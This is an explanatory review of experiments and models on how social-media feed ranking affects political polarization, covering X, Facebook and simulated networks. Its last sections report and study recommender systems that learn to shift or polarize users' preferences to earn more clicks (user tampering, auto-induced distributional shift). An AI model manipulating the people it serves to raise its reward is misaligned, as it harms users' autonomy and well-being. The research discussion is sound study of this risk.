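Most experiments start with people who have used a ranked feed for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also included people who hadn't. In 2023, X let users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological one, and about a quarter of the study's participants had been using the chronological feed. Working without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer.

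Of the 4,965 American users who completed the study, 1,206 started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked feed. The researchers measured the effect of switching ranking on in the first group and the effect of switching it off in the second.

Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked feed moved an index of users' opinions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). About 25% of those who switched said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime.

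Switching ranking off did not produce the opposite shift. The estimated effect was 0.017 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. This estimate came from three times as many people, so a small sample can't explain the difference. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people said they supported.

Ideological polarization may have increased even though there was no effect on *affective* polarization. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views stayed about the same, which may have widened the gap between the two parties' supporters on these issues. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to compare such groups reliably.

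#### Why switching off did not reverse the shift

X's ranked feed had about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, but only 3% more liberal ones. It also had 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed started following some of the accounts it showed them. By the end of the study, 11.7% of them followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

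These new follows would have kept affecting what people saw even if they had turned ranking off again. The chronological feeds of participants who had switched ranking on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. People who started following such accounts years ago because of ranking still follow them after turning it off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this also helps explain why the chronological feed changed nothing on Facebook and Instagram.

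The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Nobody in the experiment had ranking switched on and later off again, which would have tested the explanation directly. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the comparison of followed accounts covers only 556. People who had chosen that feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but people who seek out the chronological setting may also differ in ways that a survey misses, such as a wish to control what they see.

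Experiments that pay people to deactivate their accounts offer some indirect support, because leaving the platform also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues recount that Facebook users who deactivated in 2018 became less politically polarized. Participants who deactivated during the 2020 election reported fewer net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving Facebook also cuts people off from friends and groups and ends about an hour of habitual use, so these results cannot show how much of the effect came from ranking.

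### Moving hostile posts up or down

The experiments described so far changed either the whole ranking method or the political leaning of the sources. Another approach targets hostile posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers used a browser extension to reorder each participant's "For You" feed before it appeared on the screen, so they did not need X's permission either.

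A large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) first picked out the political posts. It then checked each one for eight attitudes:

- hostility towards supporters of the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep one's distance from the other side
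- a biased reading of politically disputed facts

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Before the researchers changed anything, about a third of the posts in participants' feeds were political, and 10.6% of all posts counted as hostile.

The team ran two experiments in parallel. In the first, participants used their ordinary feeds for three days, and then for a week the team moved hostile posts so far down that participants saw 91% fewer of them. In the second, the team inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure to hostile posts by 23%. Each experiment had its own comparison group. The day after each experiment ended, its participants rated people in the opposing party on the feeling thermometer.

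| Measure | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the opposing party, day after | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Warmth, asked while scrolling | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.68 points | +4.38 points |

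The figures come from the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024). Both intervals for the day after come close to zero, so either experiment alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because the effects went in the predicted directions and also appeared in separate surveys placed inside the feed. The effects did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans. The effects on anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in the final survey.

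A desire to give the answers researchers wanted seems unlikely to explain much of the result. Participants knew that the extension might alter their feeds, but about 74% said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that nobody had made.

In the Twitter audit, a feed built from users' stated preferences showed attacks on their political opponents about as often as the engagement-ranked feed did. When Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts from the user's own side, people became colder towards the other side. Giving people the political posts they want could therefore keep some of the posts most likely to polarize them.

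#### How large is two degrees?

Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects they found with about three years of the usual rise in affective polarization in the United States. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the effects come from a rating taken one day after a week-long experiment, while the change in the population has lasted for years. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the effects persist.

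These effects can't keep adding up at the rate of the first week. If each week of extra hostile posts cooled people by another 2.5 degrees, a year would cool them by about 130 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Either the feelings fade when the posts stop, or people get used to the posts and the effect levels off. A feed that always contained more hostility might still keep its users a degree or two colder than they would otherwise be.

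The study's timing and choice of participants probably made the effects larger than they would be for most people. Participants joined in July and August 2024, the summer of the attempt on Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Their feeds had to be at least 5% political, and they agreed to use X every day in a web browser instead of the app. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi called the causal mechanism convincing but warned against generalising the size of the effect from such a heated period.

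#### Time spent and likes

Reports differ on how the change affected engagement. The preprint found no statistically significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covered the article in *Science*, reported that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

The preprint's own numbers go in the same direction. With fewer hostile posts, people liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the comparison group. With more hostile posts, they liked 5.46%, compared with 4.48%. The preprint describes any effect as probably small, but 4.15% is 16% lower than 4.96%, and a difference that large, if real, would matter to a company that sells advertising. With a few hundred people in each group, the experiment could not reliably tell such a difference from chance, so it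 gives little support to the claim that a less hostile feed costs a platform nothing.

In the preprint, participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. This suggests that a ranking system could show more hostile posts simply because it shows more political posts, though in the Twitter audit that explained only part of the increase in hostility.

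### Which findings conflict

Daniel Gayo-Avello, another computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, sees the 2024 experiment as a direct challenge to the Meta studies. Quattrociocchi thinks the experiment helps reconcile the mixed evidence, because experiments that change people's ideological exposure often have little effect, while those that target animosity have a measurable one.

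The amounts of hostile content support Quattrociocchi's view. The table shows the changes in those amounts on a common scale. The figures are approximate, and the teams defined hostile content differently. Facebook used a classifier for incivility, readers judged hostility in the Twitter audit, and Piccardi and colleagues used their list of eight attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure hostility, so their row uses the difference that the audit found between the same two kinds of feed a few months earlier.

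| Experiment | Change in hostile posts per 100 seen | Length | Effect on feelings between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook, 2020 | −0.3 | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024, posts moved down | −9.7 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024, posts added | +2.4 | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023, ranking switched on | about +3 | 7 weeks | None detected |

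Nyhan and colleagues found no effect, but this does not contradict the 2024 result because they removed only about a thirtieth as much hostile content. The results from the chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram are also compatible with the 2024 result, because that feed changed much more than the amount of hostility. The two halves of the 2023 experiment are consistent with each other if the new accounts users followed explain why switching ranking off changed nothing.

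The last two rows are harder to reconcile. Switching on X's ranking in 2023 probably added about as many hostile posts as Piccardi and colleagues added in 2024, and did so for seven times as long. Yet feelings about the other party changed only in 2024.

Several differences might account for this. All the posts that Piccardi and colleagues added took the user's side, whereas X's ranking also brought in more posts by opponents. The 2024 study measured only attitudes toward people in the opposing party, while Gauthier and colleagues calculated affective polarization from ratings of both parties and combined it with partisanship, which could hide a small change in one rating. Participants in 2024 also used X daily during a campaign, while those in 2023 needed to use it only several times a month. The true effect in 2024 may also have been much smaller than 2.5 degrees, since the interval runs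 almost to zero. Chance is another possible explanation, and it needs the fewest assumptions. Repeating the 2024 experiment for two months, outside an election, would help to decide between these explanations.

Findings also do not conflict if they concern different outcomes. The 2023 experiment suggests that a feed can change people's opinions about Ukraine without changing how they feel about one another. A feed may also distort what people believe about others. Northwestern University (2026) describes a study led by William Brady on the social network Bluesky, over eight weeks around the 2024 election, in which engagement-based feeds increased moral outrage and made users worse at perceiving social norms. Misperceiving norms is closer to perceived polarization than to either of the other kinds, and a thermometer question alone could miss it.

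### What a null result over three months can rule out

The Meta experiments were large enough to rule out smaller effects than most experiments can. Among American Facebook users in general, Nyhan and colleagues could exclude effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of their eight main measures. Among the participants, before weighting the results to represent all users, they could have detected an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested feeds designed to reduce polarization, found an average effect of 0.03 standard deviations, and an effect that size would probably have shown up among Nyhan's participants. So the null result is good evidence that cutting like-minded sources by a third does not reduce polarization within three months, even slightly.

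The Facebook experiment is much weaker evidence about the causes of polarization over decades, because that process is slow. The gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other one has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Even if feeds caused all of this growth and a new feed stopped it at once, people with the new feed would be only 0.15 degrees less polarized than the rest after three months. If the gap has a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the effect is 0.0075 standard deviations, and it is smaller if the standard deviation is larger. The experiment would have missed this effect, which is less than half the size of the smallest one it could detect.

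This does not make the accusation true. Affective polarization was already rising before Facebook existed, so feeds cannot have caused all of it. But given the arithmetic, a three-month experiment can test for quick effects of changing a feed and can hardly test whether feeds contributed to a slow rise. It also cannot detect system-level effects.

Participants' earlier use of ranked feeds is a separate problem. By 2020 most had presumably used them for years, and both groups entered the experiment with the opinions and followed accounts they already had. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it does not remove any effects of earlier use that they share. If feeds had already changed people's attitudes by 2015, removing one feature of the feed in 2020 might have no effect.

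Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit but have some evidence against it. If past exposure had already shaped long-standing users, people who had joined Facebook more recently might have reacted more strongly to the change. An exploratory analysis found no difference by years since joining. This is weak evidence against applying the explanation from X to Facebook, although they changed the sources people saw and did not switch ranking off. A better test would assign new users to a ranked or chronological feed when they open their accounts and follow them for several years. Only the platforms could easily run it, since outsiders cannot intercept a feed before its user has joined.

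## Effects on whole societies that user-level experiments miss

A user-level experiment changes some people's feeds and leaves everyone else's alone. About 23,000 people took part in the like-minded sources experiment on Facebook in 2020, when the site had around 208 million active adult users in the United States. An American author with 9,000 readers on Facebook would have had, on average, one participant among them. No author could have noticed the experiment, so authors kept writing for the old ranking, and both the treatment and control groups saw posts written for that ranking.

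When a platform changes everyone's feed, other people change too. Write Y(a, b) for a person's polarization when objective a ranks their own feed and objective b ranks everyone else's. The effect of a full switch then splits into two parts:

Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = [Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)] + [Y(new, new) − Y(new, old)]

A user-level experiment estimates how changing some users' feeds affects those users while everyone else's feed stays the same. It misses the system-level effect, which is the additional effect of changing everyone else's feed too. This effect may be larger or smaller than the user-level one and may have the opposite sign. Part of it comes from people who post, because they learn which posts now spread and write more of them. Users also influence one another, since someone whose feed makes them angrier may pass the anger on to friends. The ranking algorithm is also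 trained on everyone's reactions, so altering a few thousand feeds barely affects its predictions, while switching every feed changes its training data.

To estimate the society-wide effects that user-level experiments miss, researchers have to compare whole platforms, periods or countries. These usually differ in many ways besides the system being studied, so the evidence is weaker than the evidence from experiments that randomise users' feeds.

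### Facebook's change of objective in 2018

In January 2018, Facebook changed its objective across the platform. Mark Zuckerberg said he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interaction" (MSI). He presented this as good for users' well-being and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. *Ranking for engagement*, a 2026 economic study of the change by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, says internal reports suggest that the company also wanted to raise engagement.

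The Wall Street Journal reported Facebook's weights for different interactions in 2021, using documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like earned 1 point. A reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, earned 5, as did a reshare without added text. A substantial comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.3 to 0.5 when the people interacting were not friends.

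MSI also gave newspapers and politicians an incentive to post things that users would reshare. It measured interaction between friends, so a user's like on a newspaper's post did not count towards it. According to a leaked document that Germano and colleagues quote, a public page could contribute to MSI only by posting something that users would reshare and that their friends would then discuss or reshare again. Facebook trained a model to predict this "downstream MSI" and moved posts with high predictions up the feed. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said publicly that news people shared and talked about would get a "tailwind", while news they only read would get less distribution.

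The Journal also described internal reports in which Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. A party may find it convenient to blame a formula for its attacks, but this admission was also unflattering. Experiments on individual users could not have detected this change in what the party posted. Facebook later reduced the weight of the angry face, to zero by September 2020, and softened the formula for political and health posts, though it resisted broader changes.

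### Whether politicians write for the ranking

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls engagement ranking a "selection environment". It rewards some messages, people who post learn which kinds spread, and the supply of messages available to everyone gradually changes. On this view, a ranking could do serious damage even if three months of exposure to it persuaded nobody. The article is a commentary about misinformation, so the argument needs separate evidence that people who write political posts respond to these rewards.

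Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, used a classifier to rate all 1.3 million tweets that members of the US Congress had posted since 2009. Incivility rose by 23% over a decade. Uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets, and larger rewards were followed by more uncivil tweets. Members learning from this feedback would produce that pattern, but so might a change in their followers that made incivility both more popular and more tempting.

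A larger dataset covers 7.8 million tweets, Facebook posts and email newsletters by 1,034 members of Congress between 2009 and 2022. In *Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communications*, Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues (2025) scored each message from −1 to 1 by how strongly its words identified the author's party. "Border crisis", for example, suggests a Republican and "pathway to citizenship" a Democrat. They also labelled messages by purpose and found that, on social media, attacks on the other party got much more engagement than posts about legislative achievements or help for constituents. The study has since appeared in the *American Political Science Review* (Petrova, 2026, *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*).

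The newsletters give a reason to doubt that ranking caused most of the change. On Twitter, the gap between the parties' average scores grew by 0.31, from 0.46 in 2011 to 0.77 at the end of 2022. In newsletters, which have no likes or ranked feed, it grew by 0.27, from 0.55 to 0.82. If newsletters show what would have happened without social media, feeds explain only about an eighth of the rise on Twitter. The comparison is imperfect because an office can reuse phrases that succeeded on Twitter in its newsletters.

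Which party changed more also depends on the measure. Kistner and colleagues attribute most of the growth in partisan language to Republicans, while Dolan (2026), in *Democrats are disproportionately driving the rise in angry congressional tweets, study finds*, describes a finding that Democrats account for a disproportionate share of the rise in anger.

The most direct evidence against the supply argument comes from *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026), which analysed more than 3.4 million tweets by congressional candidates in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and Trump's impeachment drew much more engagement than tweets about the economy, health care or education, but candidates mostly discussed the latter subjects, which voters cared about more. Candidates who stood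 to gain the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. One reason is that engagement falls as a candidate keeps returning to the same divisive subject, although it usually stays higher than engagement with voters' main concerns.

This result concerns topics, whereas Frimer and colleagues measured tone, so both findings may be right. For example, a candidate can keep talking about health care but spend more of each post attacking the other party's plan.

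Politicians also attack opponents for reasons that have little to do with feeds. A legislator who devotes 5% of their communication to personal attacks gets about as much cable news coverage as one who devotes 45% to policy debate, according to a researcher quoted in PsyPost's *Republican lawmakers lead the trend of using insults to chase media attention*. In an interview with Grossmann (2025), *If we don't like polarizing politicians, why do we get them?*, the political scientist Mia Costa says attacks also bring in donations, though she finds that most Americans dislike such rhetoric. Kaslovsky and Kistner's *Responsive rhetoric* found that legislators also adjust how partisan their posts are when new boundaries change their district's politics.

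So politicians respond to audiences, and engagement is one signal of what an audience wants. None of these studies compares the same politicians under different ranking weights, which would be necessary to separate the effect of the objective from the effect of having a large, partisan audience online.

### Rankings that feed on their own results

A ranking can also become more extreme without any change in what authors write. In the model by Germano and colleagues, users arrive one after another, click on a news item and may then "highlight" it, meaning like or share it. A click adds 1 to the item's popularity and a highlight adds a further η (the Greek letter eta), a weight the platform chooses. More popular items appear higher, where later users are more likely to click on them. On average:

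popularity gained per click = 1 + η × (share of readers who highlight the item)

Suppose 10% of those who read a moderate article highlight it, compared with 30% for an extreme one. If η, the weight on highlights, is 0, each article's ranking score rises by 1 per click. If η is 10, the moderate article's score rises by an average of 2 per click and the extreme one's by 4. The extreme article then climbs the ranking, and moderate readers click on it more often because it is near the top, which raises it further.

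The result depends on assuming that people with extreme views highlight more than others. Evidence from Facebook supports this for political news, but sharing of sport and entertainment shows no such pattern. If everyone is equally likely to highlight, a larger η instead reduces polarization in the model, because most users are near the centre and their reactions lift moderate items. The same weight could therefore improve a feed of restaurant reviews but make a political feed more extreme.

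D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested a version of the model with real people. They first showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten articles about the same event, labelled left, centre or right. Each step down the list reduced an article's chance of being clicked by about 8%, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as an otherwise equal one at the bottom. People with strongly left or right views said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

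In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed with participants' choices. The researchers ran 24 separate rankings, each built from about 250 interactions. Half counted only clicks and showed everyone the same order. The others gave a highlight 100 times the weight of a click and kept separate lists for the left, the centre and the right. Because the researchers assigned people to whole rankings, earlier participants could affect what later ones saw, as on a real platform.

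In the rankings that rewarded highlights, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrist articles fell from an average position of 2.4 in the clicks-only rankings to 3.9 on the left's lists and 5.5 on the right's. Participants in the centre showed no significant change.

This is good evidence that the feedback loop can work, but the contrast between the two kinds of ranking was extreme. The experiment also changed the weight and the separation of the lists at the same time, and simulations suggest that the separation mattered more. There were only three rankings for each combination of topic and method, so the significance tests had to rely on clicks within a ranking, which influence one another, but grouping the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50 gave the same pattern of results. D'Ignazi and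 colleagues measured what people clicked on and did not test whether it changed their attitudes.

### What surveys show about the 2018 change

Germano and colleagues looked for a change in attitudes by comparing surveys from before and after Facebook introduced MSI. They used a difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the change among people who were not exposed to the new ranking from the change among people who were. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

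Their Italian data came from the polling company Ipsos, which interviewed representative samples between June 2017 and June 2018. Ipsos did not ask about Facebook, so the researchers counted people as exposed if the internet was one of their main sources for forming political opinions. Almost 80% of Italian internet users were on Facebook at the time. For the United States, they used Pew Research Center surveys from 2016 to 2019, which let them compare Facebook users with people who used other social media.

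| Country and outcome | Average before the change | Estimated effect | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: non-moderate political position | 36% | +4.6 points | 0.10 |
| Italy: affective polarization index | 1.21 | +0.067 | 0.12 |
| US: "very liberal" or "very conservative" | 19% | +7.2 points | 0.19 |

The estimates use the strictest controls and are converted here into standard deviations. The article's text puts the effect on affective polarization at about 0.9 standard deviations, but its table implies 0.12. The American estimate ranges from 4.4 to 7.3 points depending on the controls, and it comes from surveys taken at irregular intervals.

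Italy's general election of 4 March 2018 is a serious rival explanation. The effect on political positions becomes statistically significant from the third month after Facebook's change, close to the election. The campaign might have affected people who followed politics online more than those who relied on television. Because each survey interviewed new people, the campaign might also have changed who counted as exposed by drawing committed partisans online. Germano and colleagues found larger effects when they left out January to March, but everyone interviewed from April to June had just lived through the election.

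The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If the standard deviation were 20 degrees on a feeling thermometer, 0.12 standard deviations would be 2.4 degrees, so polarization would have risen in six months by about as much as it usually rises in four years in the United States. However, the 95% interval is wide and extends down to about 0.01 standard deviations. The method would instead understate the effect if newspapers and television copied what did well on Facebook, because the change would then have affected the comparison group too.

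Germano and colleagues suggest that such platform-wide effects could explain why Meta's 2020 experiments found no change in attitudes. That is possible, but the Italian estimates alone cannot establish it because they don't separate these effects well enough from those of the election.

### Countries and age groups

*Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups* (Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2017) compares the growth of polarization across groups of Americans, using an index of eight measures. Polarization grew most in the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. People over 65 polarized more than those aged 18 to 39, although far fewer of them were online. If personal use of the internet were the main cause of polarization, the heaviest users should have polarized fastest.

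This is strong evidence against the claim that people's own time online caused most of the rise in polarization. It is weaker evidence against system-level effects, because comparing groups within one country, like a user-level experiment, can miss effects that reach users and non-users alike. For example, an 80-year-old without an account may hear on television an attack that a politician first tried out on Twitter.

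Comparing countries avoids part of this problem because a country's average includes effects that spread through its politics and media. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), by the same three economists, covers twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. Affective polarization rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries, and fell in six, including Germany and Sweden, even though internet use spread in all twelve. The internet therefore does not polarize every society that adopts it. If feeds contributed to the rise in the United States, they probably did so together with something more specific to that country, such as its two-party system or partisan cable news.

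But internet use is only a rough proxy for engagement-based ranking, and most of those four decades passed before ranked feeds existed. A closer test would be whether polarization sped up more after January 2018 in countries where most people got their news from Facebook than in countries where few did.

### Networks of simulated users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg tested whether a social network would polarize without an algorithm designed to maximise engagement. They built a small network whose users were language models with profiles based on an American election survey. The simulated users could post, repost and follow one another. They sorted themselves into partisan clusters, a few accounts gained most of the attention, and posts by more partisan users spread further. A chronological feed distributed attention more evenly but increased the advantage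 of users with extreme views.

The simulation suggests that following and reposting can produce these patterns without a system that predicts clicks and replies. Engagement still plays a role, because a repost is a form of engagement that spreads a post. The polarization was in who followed whom and whose posts spread, so the simulation does not show that anyone would have come to dislike the other side more.

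How far to trust simulated users depends on how researchers built and checked them. The simulated users of D'Ignazi and colleagues are little more than tables of probabilities estimated from the 432 people in the first experiment. The simulated results had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the second experiment across the eight combinations of topic and ranking. Some of that agreement reflects differences between topics that the first experiment had already measured, but the simulations also predicted the direction of the changes in new participants.

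Language models can imitate a much wider range of behaviour, but this makes them harder to check. They learned how partisans behave partly from text written on platforms that already ranked by engagement, so they may reproduce the effects of that ranking in a network that doesn't use it. They may also portray Republicans and Democrats as stereotypes. Because the same model generates every user's behaviour, its errors don't average out as individual quirks do in a real crowd. Larooij and Törnberg themselves criticised the weak validation of such simulations in a separate review. Their network can show that a mechanism is possible, but it can't measure how much of the hostility on a real platform that mechanism causes. The 2023 Twitter audit is better evidence for that because it compared real feeds.

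## Whether a recommender gains by changing its users' views

In the studies described so far, any change in people's attitudes is a side effect of ranking for engagement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, argued that changing people can itself be a way for a recommender to score well. A system set to maximise clicks can look for posts that a user already likes. According to Russell, it can do better by altering the user so that their clicks become easier to predict. His argument has four premises:

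- The system maximises clicks over time, and not just the next click.
- The posts people see can change their tastes.
- People with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the system can more reliably find posts they will click.
- The system can learn from experience which posts change people in this way.

If all four hold, the system learns to make users more extreme, although nobody programmed it to. In the book, Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he wrote only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism in many countries.

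### A model with two kinds of user

In an example with invented numbers, a feed shows a user 20 political posts, each either mild or extreme. The user starts as a moderate, who clicks a mild post with probability 0.5 and an extreme one with probability 0.4. Each extreme post has a 10% chance of turning a moderate into a partisan, who clicks extreme posts with probability 0.8 and stays partisan.

A system that looks one step ahead compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows a mild post. The user stays moderate, so the system makes the same choice every time and collects 10 clicks on average. If it showed only extreme posts, the chance that the user was still moderate when post number t appeared would be 0.9^(t − 1), which gives:

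expected clicks = sum over t = 1 to 20 of (0.8 − 0.4 × 0.9^(t − 1)) ≈ 12.5

About 88% of users would end up as partisans.

A system that plans ahead can find this strategy because it counts later clicks. Engineers usually build such systems with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of choices. Showing a moderate user an extreme post loses 0.1 clicks now but has a 10% chance of adding 0.3 clicks to every later post. The average gain is 0.03 clicks per later post, so showing the extreme post increases expected total clicks if at least four posts remain after it. The best plan is to make the first 16 posts extreme, then switch to mild ones if the user is still moderate.

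The result depends on the assumed probabilities. If an extreme post converted only one moderate in a hundred, the system would gain from showing it only if at least 34 posts were still to come, so a system planning over 20 posts would show only mild ones. If instead moderates clicked extreme posts with probability 0.6, even the one-step system would show extreme posts from the start, and it too would turn 88% of users into partisans.

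Simply selecting the posts that people click can therefore polarize users as much as Russell's mechanism does. In his mechanism, by contrast, the system shows a post that the user is less likely to click now because the post makes the user more profitable later.

### How training can expose the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system acts on an incentive to change its own incoming data. They call such a change "auto-induced distributional shift". A recommender can cause one by changing users' interests, or by driving some users away so that the rest are easier to predict. The incentive is hidden if the system does not learn to act on it, even though doing so would improve its score.

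One of their tests is a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next. The researchers trained programs to maximise only the current round's score. With ordinary training, the programs almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many programs now learned to cooperate, giving up points in the current round to score more in later ones, although their reward had not changed. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs even without the outer loop.

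In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop made predictions more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows how training can increase drift but doesn't show that real users' interests drift. They also tried moving programs between environments so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

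Companies run a similar outer loop when they use A/B tests, which show randomly chosen users one of two versions of a feed, and keep the version that scores better. Russell conceded in an endnote that a simple system trained to predict clicks may not change its users unless it is also subject to such testing. Suppose a company tests an always-mild feed against an always-extreme one on the moderates in the two-state model. It keeps the mild feed if it counts clicks over six posts but the extreme feed if it counts them over 20, even though neither version plans ahead.

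### Simulated recommenders that polarize their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, formally defined the problem. In their causal diagram, a recommendation changes a user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the system's reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can increase its expected reward through this chain of effects. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations couldn't change preferences.

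They then trained a recommender with Q-learning to offer each simulated user 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users, but not centrists, more likely to click their own side's articles afterwards. With left-wing users, the system used roughly the first quarter of the session to learn their preferences. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and then it switched to left-wing ones. It followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with the sides swapped. It showed centrists what they already preferred.

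A much simpler system got about as many clicks. It recommended at random for ten rounds and then stayed with whichever source had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced a system that tampered when a safer strategy would have done about as well. But it also means that, in this simulation, a company could give up tampering without losing many clicks.

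The simulation's main assumption is doubtful too. In the 2020 Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, users saw more content from the other side and did not become detectably more polarized.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking for such effects before releasing a recommender. A company would train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how their tastes would change under the new system. It would compare the result with users' original tastes and with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The company could also use these two baselines in training, scoring the recommender well only if its choices suit the baseline tastes as well as the current ones.

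The researchers tested the idea on simulated users. The table gives the total value of the chosen items, judged by three sets of tastes. The first column of figures corresponds to engagement.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

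Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the items users chose had no value to them when judged by their original tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced the planning system's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. The one-step recommender shifted tastes in the same direction as the planning one, though less strongly, so a ban on planning would not remove the problem.

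These simulations show that ordinary training methods can find the strategy Russell described if it exists. Because the researchers chose how the simulated users react, the results don't show whether it exists on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues, for example, deliberately made users with certain tastes more predictable. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice.

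### Whether deployed recommenders plan ahead

X's published ranking formula adds up predictions of what a user will do with one post, so it accounts only for the user's immediate response. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the common approach and says that reinforcement learning is still rare in recommenders as large as X's.

Their own system, built at the image-sharing company Pinterest, does plan ahead within a single session. In a test on 40 million users of a video feed, people watched 8.85% more videos than with a one-step ranker, and watched 15.81% more videos for at least ten seconds. Planning can therefore increase viewing substantially, but this system gives little weight to distant clicks. It counts each click as 75% of a click one post earlier, so a click ten posts ahead counts for about 6% of one now. With that discount in the two-state model,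 0.3 extra clicks on every later post are worth 0.9 clicks now. A 10% chance of those extra clicks is worth 0.09, just less than the 0.1 clicks lost by showing an extreme post, so the system would keep showing mild posts.

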